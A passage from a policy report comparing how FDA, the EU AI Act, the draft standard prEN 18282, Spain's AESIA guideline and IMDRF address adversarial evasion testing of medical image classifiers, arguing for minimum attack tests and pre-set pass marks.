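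In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in CR515, including adversarial evasion, which it describes as crafted inputs designed to cause misclassifications while the model is in use. The firm also describes guidance on modelling threats, linking risks to patient safety and reducing them at each stage of a device's life. These public descriptions show that CR515 treats evasion as a threat manufacturers should consider, but they don't mention a required attack, budget or pass mark. A statement that a manufacturer followed CR515 therefore isn't evidence that its classifier withstood any particular search.

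FDA's recognition may still influence manufacturers. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed, expects that companies will have to show how they took CR515 into account. He has seen FDA copy text from officially optional standards into letters about deficient submissions. He also criticises CR515 for not explaining how its advice fits into existing software development controls, which leaves much room for interpretation. A manufacturer that ran a long adaptive attack and one that only wrote a paragraph about the risk could therefore both claim to have considered evasion.

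### What FDA asks during review

The law firm Hogan Lovells reports, from its own work, a "dramatic increase" in the number of cybersecurity questions that FDA asks about AI devices. It says some questions concern products that don't connect to the internet, such as those with only a USB port. The firm gives no counts, and because it advises device companies, it has a commercial interest in describing review as demanding. Its examples are data management, poisoned data and access to personal data. None involves evasion, so the report doesn't show that reviewers are asking for adversarial attack testing.

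If the public summary of an FDA decision doesn't mention an adversarial test, a reader can't tell whether the manufacturer ran one. In the draft, FDA recommends that a summary describe how the device uses AI, the class of model and its limitations, the data used to develop and validate it, the confidence of its predictions and plans for updating it. This list doesn't include attack results, so a summary can follow the recommendations completely without them. The cybersecurity evidence belongs in another part of the submission, and summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

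The recommended summary also partly conflicts with Bortsova and colleagues' advice to withhold a model's architecture and the names of its public training datasets. An attacker learns little from the term "convolutional neural network", but knowing the source of the training data could help them build a substitute model. A manufacturer that follows FDA's recommendations might therefore publish information that helps an attacker and omit the attack results that a hospital needs.

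Hospitals can ask manufacturers for more information. Henry suggests asking which threats the manufacturer modelled and what it assumed about input data. For a diagnostic classifier, a hospital should also ask which adversarial attacks the manufacturer ran, and with what budget and settings.

### Should FDA name a minimum attack?

FDA has good reasons to keep its guidance flexible. As the CT examples showed, a change of 8/255 can be trivial in one image and large enough to erase a lesion in another, so a single perturbation budget for all devices would make little sense. A fixed list of attacks would also be slow to update. By October 2026, the AI draft guidance had gone about 21 months without being finalized, and a new attack can make an old test obsolete sooner than that. Manufacturers might also train their models to pass the named attacks, which would make the results less informative.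 A fixed list also could not replace adaptive attacks.

These are strong arguments against treating a standard attack as proof of robustness, but they don't show that FDA should avoid naming one. A basic attack also takes little computing time. Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 images using PGD, with 1,000 steps from each of 10 starting points. That takes 10 million gradient computations, or about five and a half hours at an assumed speed of 500 per second. Large three-dimensional CT models would take much longer, and an adaptive attack also needs expert work. Even so, running a basic white-box attack seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle for most makers of image classifiers.

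FDA also already asks manufacturers to explain why their testing suits the model's risks, but names fuzz and penetration testing as the minimum. For image classifiers with a credible risk of evasion, it could add a white-box attack on the whole system, including any detector or purifier, and a second attack that doesn't use gradients. Manufacturers would choose and justify a budget for their type of image, and report the settings and convergence checks from the previous section. FDA could exempt devices for which evasion poses little risk.

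A single pass mark for all devices would be harder to justify. In the two-sign example, a high pass mark would force the manufacturer to give up ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which might harm more patients than attackers would. It would be better for manufacturers to set a pass mark for each device in advance and defend it to the reviewer, as FDA already recommends for clinical studies.

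The minimum attack would mainly help reviewers identify bad classifiers, whatever the manufacturer said about adversarial training. A classifier that passed would still need closer examination.

FDA could recommend such a test when it finalises its draft AI guidance. To make the test compulsory, the agency could issue regulations under section 524B or require the test as a special control when it authorises a new type of diagnostic device.

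## European and international standards on evasion of medical device AI

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, will require makers of many diagnostic classifiers to address adversarial examples from 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a pass mark, so the duty could mean testing with anything from a long adaptive attack to a single run of FGSM. What makers must do will depend largely on a European technical standard that was still a draft in May 2026.

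### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. The cybersecurity guideline of Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reprints the article in full.

Paragraph 4 deals with errors and faults in a system or its surroundings, which is close to ordinary robustness. Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. A system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must also address weaknesses specific to AI. Where appropriate, it needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

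- poisoned training data;
- poisoned pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- model flaws.

Because the Act treats faults and attacks separately, a manufacturer can't satisfy paragraph 5 just by showing that its classifier tolerates noisy images or a new scanner. But a detector that catches ordinary PGD images is a measure to detect evasion even if an adaptive attack gets past it, as happened to most of the detectors that Yao and colleagues tested. The general duty to withstand attackers therefore gives a reviewer a better reason to ask for an adaptive test than the requirement to have such measures.

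If "unauthorised third parties" is read narrowly, the duty to withstand them doesn't cover an authorised user, such as the dishonest dermatologist imagined by Finlayson and colleagues. FDA's security objectives raised the same problem. AESIA reads the phrase more broadly and includes attacks by legitimate users and by staff who act outside their role. The list of measures also supports the broader reading, because it describes adversarial examples by their effect on the model, regardless of who made them.

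Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, they must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it. Hospitals should therefore learn more than they would from the public summaries that FDA recommends, but neither article lists attack settings among the required information, and readers need those settings to judge the result.

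### Which devices the Act covers

The EU regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Both laws predate the AI Act, and the official guidance on how they fit with it is the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states. The MDCG and the board that coordinates the AI Act jointly endorsed the guidance, which isn't legally binding.

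According to MDCG, an AI device is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and the device laws must require a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, to examine it. The second condition depends on the device's risk class:

| Device | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I, with a few exceptions such as sterile devices | No |
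| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes |
| Device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption | No |

Software that informs a diagnosis normally falls in MDR class IIa or higher, so most commercial X-ray and CT classifiers should be high-risk. A hospital that trains a classifier for its own patients under the in-house exemption would not have to meet Article 15, although the same attack could harm its patients too.

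The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including cybersecurity, as part of the medical device procedure, so manufacturers don't need a separate assessment. They can put all their evidence in one technical file. For medium-risk devices, the notified body examines a sample of files. If a manufacturer has ten class IIa classifiers in one category, the notified body has to assess at least one representative file before it issues the certificate, so it might not see the attack results for the other nine before then.

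MDCG's answer on cybersecurity mentions data poisoning, model poisoning and unauthorised access but not evasion. It does refer to the Act's requirement to address AI-specific weaknesses, which covers evasion, but a manufacturer that relied on the answer alone could overlook that kind of attack.

### The 2028 date

The EU's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 August 2028. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, gives both dates, and the law firm CMS lists medical devices among the products that have until the later date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the amendment on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect three days later.

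The EU is also revising the MDR and IVDR, as Medtech Insight's *AI Act Is Officially Published* notes. The date in law remains 2 August 2028, and it will be unclear whether the reform moves that date until legislators adopt it.

The reform could also make the date less important without changing it. Since a device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines whether it is high-risk, moving a type of diagnostic software into a class that needs no notified body would exempt it from Article 15. Legislators could also apply the AI Act's high-risk duties to devices only through the device laws. A Mondaq commentary on the provisional Omnibus deal described its treatment of the overlap with device law as a "partial compromise", so this issue may come up again.

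Manufacturers have security duties before 2028. MDCG points out that the MDR and IVDR already require them to keep risks acceptable, including risks from poor security, and to provide a high level of protection in light of the state of the art. But those laws don't explicitly address risks specific to AI.

### Thresholds set in advance

The AI Act's rules on testing may matter more for evasion than Article 15. According to the MDCG, manufacturers must test high-risk devices against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The tests must show that the device performs consistently and complies with the Act. Since compliance includes meeting Article 15, a notified body could reasonably expect a threshold for accuracy under attack.

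Setting the threshold in advance stops a manufacturer from lowering it after a bad result, but it doesn't make the attack stronger. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier worked example had set a threshold in advance requiring at least 70% of films to survive FGSM at a budget of 1/255. The classifier would pass with 74%, although only 22% survived the adaptive attack.

A more useful threshold would set a minimum standard for the attack as well as the classifier. For example, the manufacturer could commit to testing with an adaptive attack that finds at least 95% of planted adversarial examples, and require the classifier to withstand it on 70% of films. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the manufacturer, so the details would have to come from standards or the notified body.

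### The draft standard prEN 18282

The main candidate standard is prEN 18282, a draft that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC prepared at the European Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents it as support for Article 15(5). Following such a standard is voluntary under EU product law, but once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

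The draft went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC warn that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard yet. StandICT.eu's undated catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* also lists it as a draft.

The public sample contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and a full list of contents. The requirements themselves are in the paid text. The clause titles show which subjects the draft covers, but not how much it demands:

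| Clause | Subject shown by its title | What the title leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Identifying threats and linking them to weaknesses and measures | Whether the provider must state which image changes an attacker may make |
| 10.3 | Preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling evasion | Whether the provider must show that its defences work |
| 11.2 | Events in a system's life that trigger testing | Whether a newly published attack is one of them |
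| 11.5.2 | Identifying relevant adversarial attacks | Whether patches and geometric changes count as well as pixel noise |
| 11.5.3 | Designing and running the tests | Whether the tester must check convergence |
| 11.5.4 | Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge | Whether white-box or adaptive tests are compulsory |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | Whether there is a pass mark, and who sets it |
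| 12.6 | Documenting measures and tests | Whether the file must include attack settings |

The CEN and CENELEC draft gives adversarial testing its own clause. Judging by the clause titles alone, it goes further than FDA's January 2025 draft, which names only fuzz and penetration testing as a minimum.

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, starts on page 37 and clause 11.6 starts on page 38, so all four parts of clause 11.5 take up less than two pages. The acceptance criteria share page 39 with two other testing clauses and the start of clause 12. The draft also applies to every kind of high-risk system, including ones that don't use images. It is therefore unlikely to contain a perturbation budget in grey levels or Hounsfield units, or a single pass mark for medical classifiers. Providers probably have to choose and justify their own.

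Clause 11.5.4 could make the biggest difference. If it only requires providers to state what they assume the attacker knows, a manufacturer could assume an outsider with a poor substitute model. The retinal tests by Bortsova and colleagues showed that this choice can greatly raise the reported robustness. Manufacturers would lose most of that freedom if the clause made white-box access the default. The clause would also be a natural place to require that the attacker know about any detector or purifier, which would make the test adaptive.

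The acceptance criteria matter almost as much. According to its scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. A criterion such as "no attack succeeded" would be objective, but a manufacturer that searched poorly for attacks would be more likely to meet it.

### Definitions and exceptions in the draft

CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour by the AI system. They compare the input with "a typical or expected input", whereas a perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change a particular image. The definition doesn't say what counts as small or require the correct diagnosis to stay the same, so a tester could count an image as an adversarial example even if the attacker had erased the lesion from it.

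Their definition of model evasion is broader. It covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, however much the input is altered, so it includes patches and arguably the forged lung tumours of Mirsky and colleagues. Both definitions refer to the behaviour of the AI system and not just the model. This supports testing the classifier together with its detector, although a definition alone doesn't require it.

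The introduction to the draft also allows a provider to use an alternative, justified in the technical file, when a technique isn't reasonably attainable. This exception makes sense for a large three-dimensional CT model for which no certificate is practical. It would be a poor reason to leave out PGD on an ordinary X-ray classifier, because the attack takes a few hours of computing.

CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks and that the aim is evidence-based mitigation "in line with the state of the art". A notified body could cite that phrase to reject an evaluation based only on FGSM, since researchers have known for years that such results can be badly wrong. The argument would be stronger if the final text of clause 11.5 supported it.

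### Formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs like those behind robustness certificates.

Formal methods still require someone to decide what to prove. A manufacturer might prove that no change of up to 0.1/255 per pixel alters a diagnosis, but this would be of little use against an attacker who can change each pixel by 1/255. For the large networks in many diagnostic products, formal methods can supplement testing with a strong attack but will rarely replace it.

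Following prEN 18282 would not by itself require a manufacturer to use ISO/IEC 24029-2, because the European draft has no normative references (other documents that users must also apply).

### The Spanish guideline

AESIA wrote its guideline to help companies prepare for the AI Act until European standards are ready. The version of 10 December 2025 isn't binding and predates the Omnibus. Its worked examples are a system that grants public aid and one that records attendance at work, so it contains no advice on scanners or lesions. But it is more specific about adversarial tests than MDCG's guidance.

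AESIA advises providers to:

- develop a rigorous threat model that covers all possible routes of attack;
- have one team build the model and another attack it with white-box, grey-box and black-box methods (grey-box means partial knowledge);
- test whether attacks prepared on other models transfer to theirs;
- run penetration tests that include evasion attacks;
- simulate adversarial attacks during periodic audits.

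AESIA advises the team to attack the model as well during penetration tests, which FDA's draft does not do. AESIA also names free tools for this, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox.

In the public aid example, the attacking team runs automated tests every time the other team changes the model. The tests repeat known attacks, and the attacking team adds new ones as they become public. This is a good way to detect when an update has reopened an old weakness, but it isn't enough to test a new defence, because Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. A separate team with white-box access could design an adaptive attack, but the guideline's lists of controls don't explicitly include this step, and they contain no perturbation budget or pass mark.

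Some of the defences against evasion in AESIA's guideline have a poor record, which the guideline does not mention. It suggests randomising inputs and using defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. An adaptive attack completely broke one randomised defence, as described earlier, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had defeated defensive distillation by 2016. The guideline also recommends separate networks that detect adversarial inputs, but Carlini and Wagner repeatedly evaded such detectors. A provider could follow the advice on defences, run a standard attack and get a misleadingly reassuring result.

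Another suggestion is to raise an alarm when the model's confidence is low. This could catch some unusual images, but it wouldn't have caught the white-box PGD images of Finlayson and colleagues, which the classifiers got wrong with an average confidence of 100%.

AESIA's advice on access is better supported. It recommends avoiding widely used models where possible, which fits Bortsova and colleagues' finding that shared pretraining helped attacks transfer between retinal classifiers. It also suggests keeping a history of inputs and raising an alarm when many are nearly identical. This could detect a query attack such as Square Attack, but not a transfer attack.

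AESIA advises providers to protect the system well enough that publishing the model's source code would not create a weakness. The obvious way to test this is with a white-box attack.

### The draft from international device regulators

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together authorities from several parts of the world to align their approaches. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93), dated 7 April 2026, covers AI devices from planning to withdrawal. IMDRF describes the draft as neither regulation nor guidance, and national regulators may adopt all, some or none of it.

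The cybersecurity section of the IMDRF document mentions evasion once, alongside model inversion (recovering training data) and model extraction (copying the model). It says much more about protecting data from theft and poisoning. It suggests threat modelling and risk assessment, but no attack test.

Under "Model Robustness" in the section on validation, IMDRF suggests stress testing and sensitivity analysis to see how "noise, outliers, and adversarial attacks" affect a model. It also calls red teaming, in which a team deliberately looks for weaknesses, a valuable method. The cybersecurity section includes neither suggestion.

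Putting noise and adversarial attacks in the same list could encourage manufacturers to use one test for both. Sensitivity analysis means changing the input and recording how the output changes. The tester could change pixels at random, which is the extremely weak search described earlier, or follow the gradient, which is close to FGSM. Both fit the term, and IMDRF doesn't say which one a manufacturer should use to test for deliberate attacks.

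The draft's advice on acceptance criteria is useful, although it concerns performance in general. IMDRF considers it essential to choose these criteria during planning, and lists factors that affect whether performance is good enough, such as how serious the disease is, whether later checks could catch an error and how independently the device acts. By that reasoning, software that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist would need higher accuracy under attack than software that gives a second opinion. Manufacturers should be careful about relying on later checks, though, because some attacks, such as the forged CT scans of Mirsky and colleagues, can also deceive the person doing the checking.

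IMDRF's security suggestions include hosting a device locally, where possible, to reduce unwanted access. This could make evasion easier. Local hosting keeps patient data off outside networks, but it also puts a copy of the software in every hospital that uses it. Someone who obtained a copy could query it without limit or extract the model's parameters. A manufacturer that chooses local hosting therefore has more reason to run a white-box test.

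### Comparing the documents

The table includes the United States documents from the previous section and the 2022 guideline that Chinese authorities use when registering AI devices. "Not established" means the answer is unconfirmed, which is different from "no". The entries for MDCG and IMDRF cover their advice on cybersecurity, testing and validation.

| Document | Legal force | Threat model | Budget | Several attack families | Adaptive attacks | Pass mark |
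|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on testing and Article 15 | Binding; for devices from 2 August 2028 | Not by name | No | No | No | Provider sets thresholds in advance |
| MDCG 2025-6 | Non-binding guidance | Asks for a risk assessment | No | No | No | Repeats the Act's rule on thresholds |
| prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) | Draft of a voluntary standard | Clause on identifying threats; details not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Clause on acceptance criteria; details not established |
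| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Spanish guideline (AESIA) | Non-binding guidance | Yes | None in its lists of controls | None in its lists of controls | Not by name; advises white-box attacks by a separate team | None in its lists of controls |
| N93 (IMDRF) | Draft; neither regulation nor guidance | Suggested | No | No | Not by name; suggests red teaming | Manufacturer sets acceptance criteria |
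| Chinese guideline for AI devices (2022) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Non-binding draft | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance (2026) | Final, non-binding | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AAMI CR515 (2025) | Voluntary; recognised by FDA | Gives guidance on modelling threats | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
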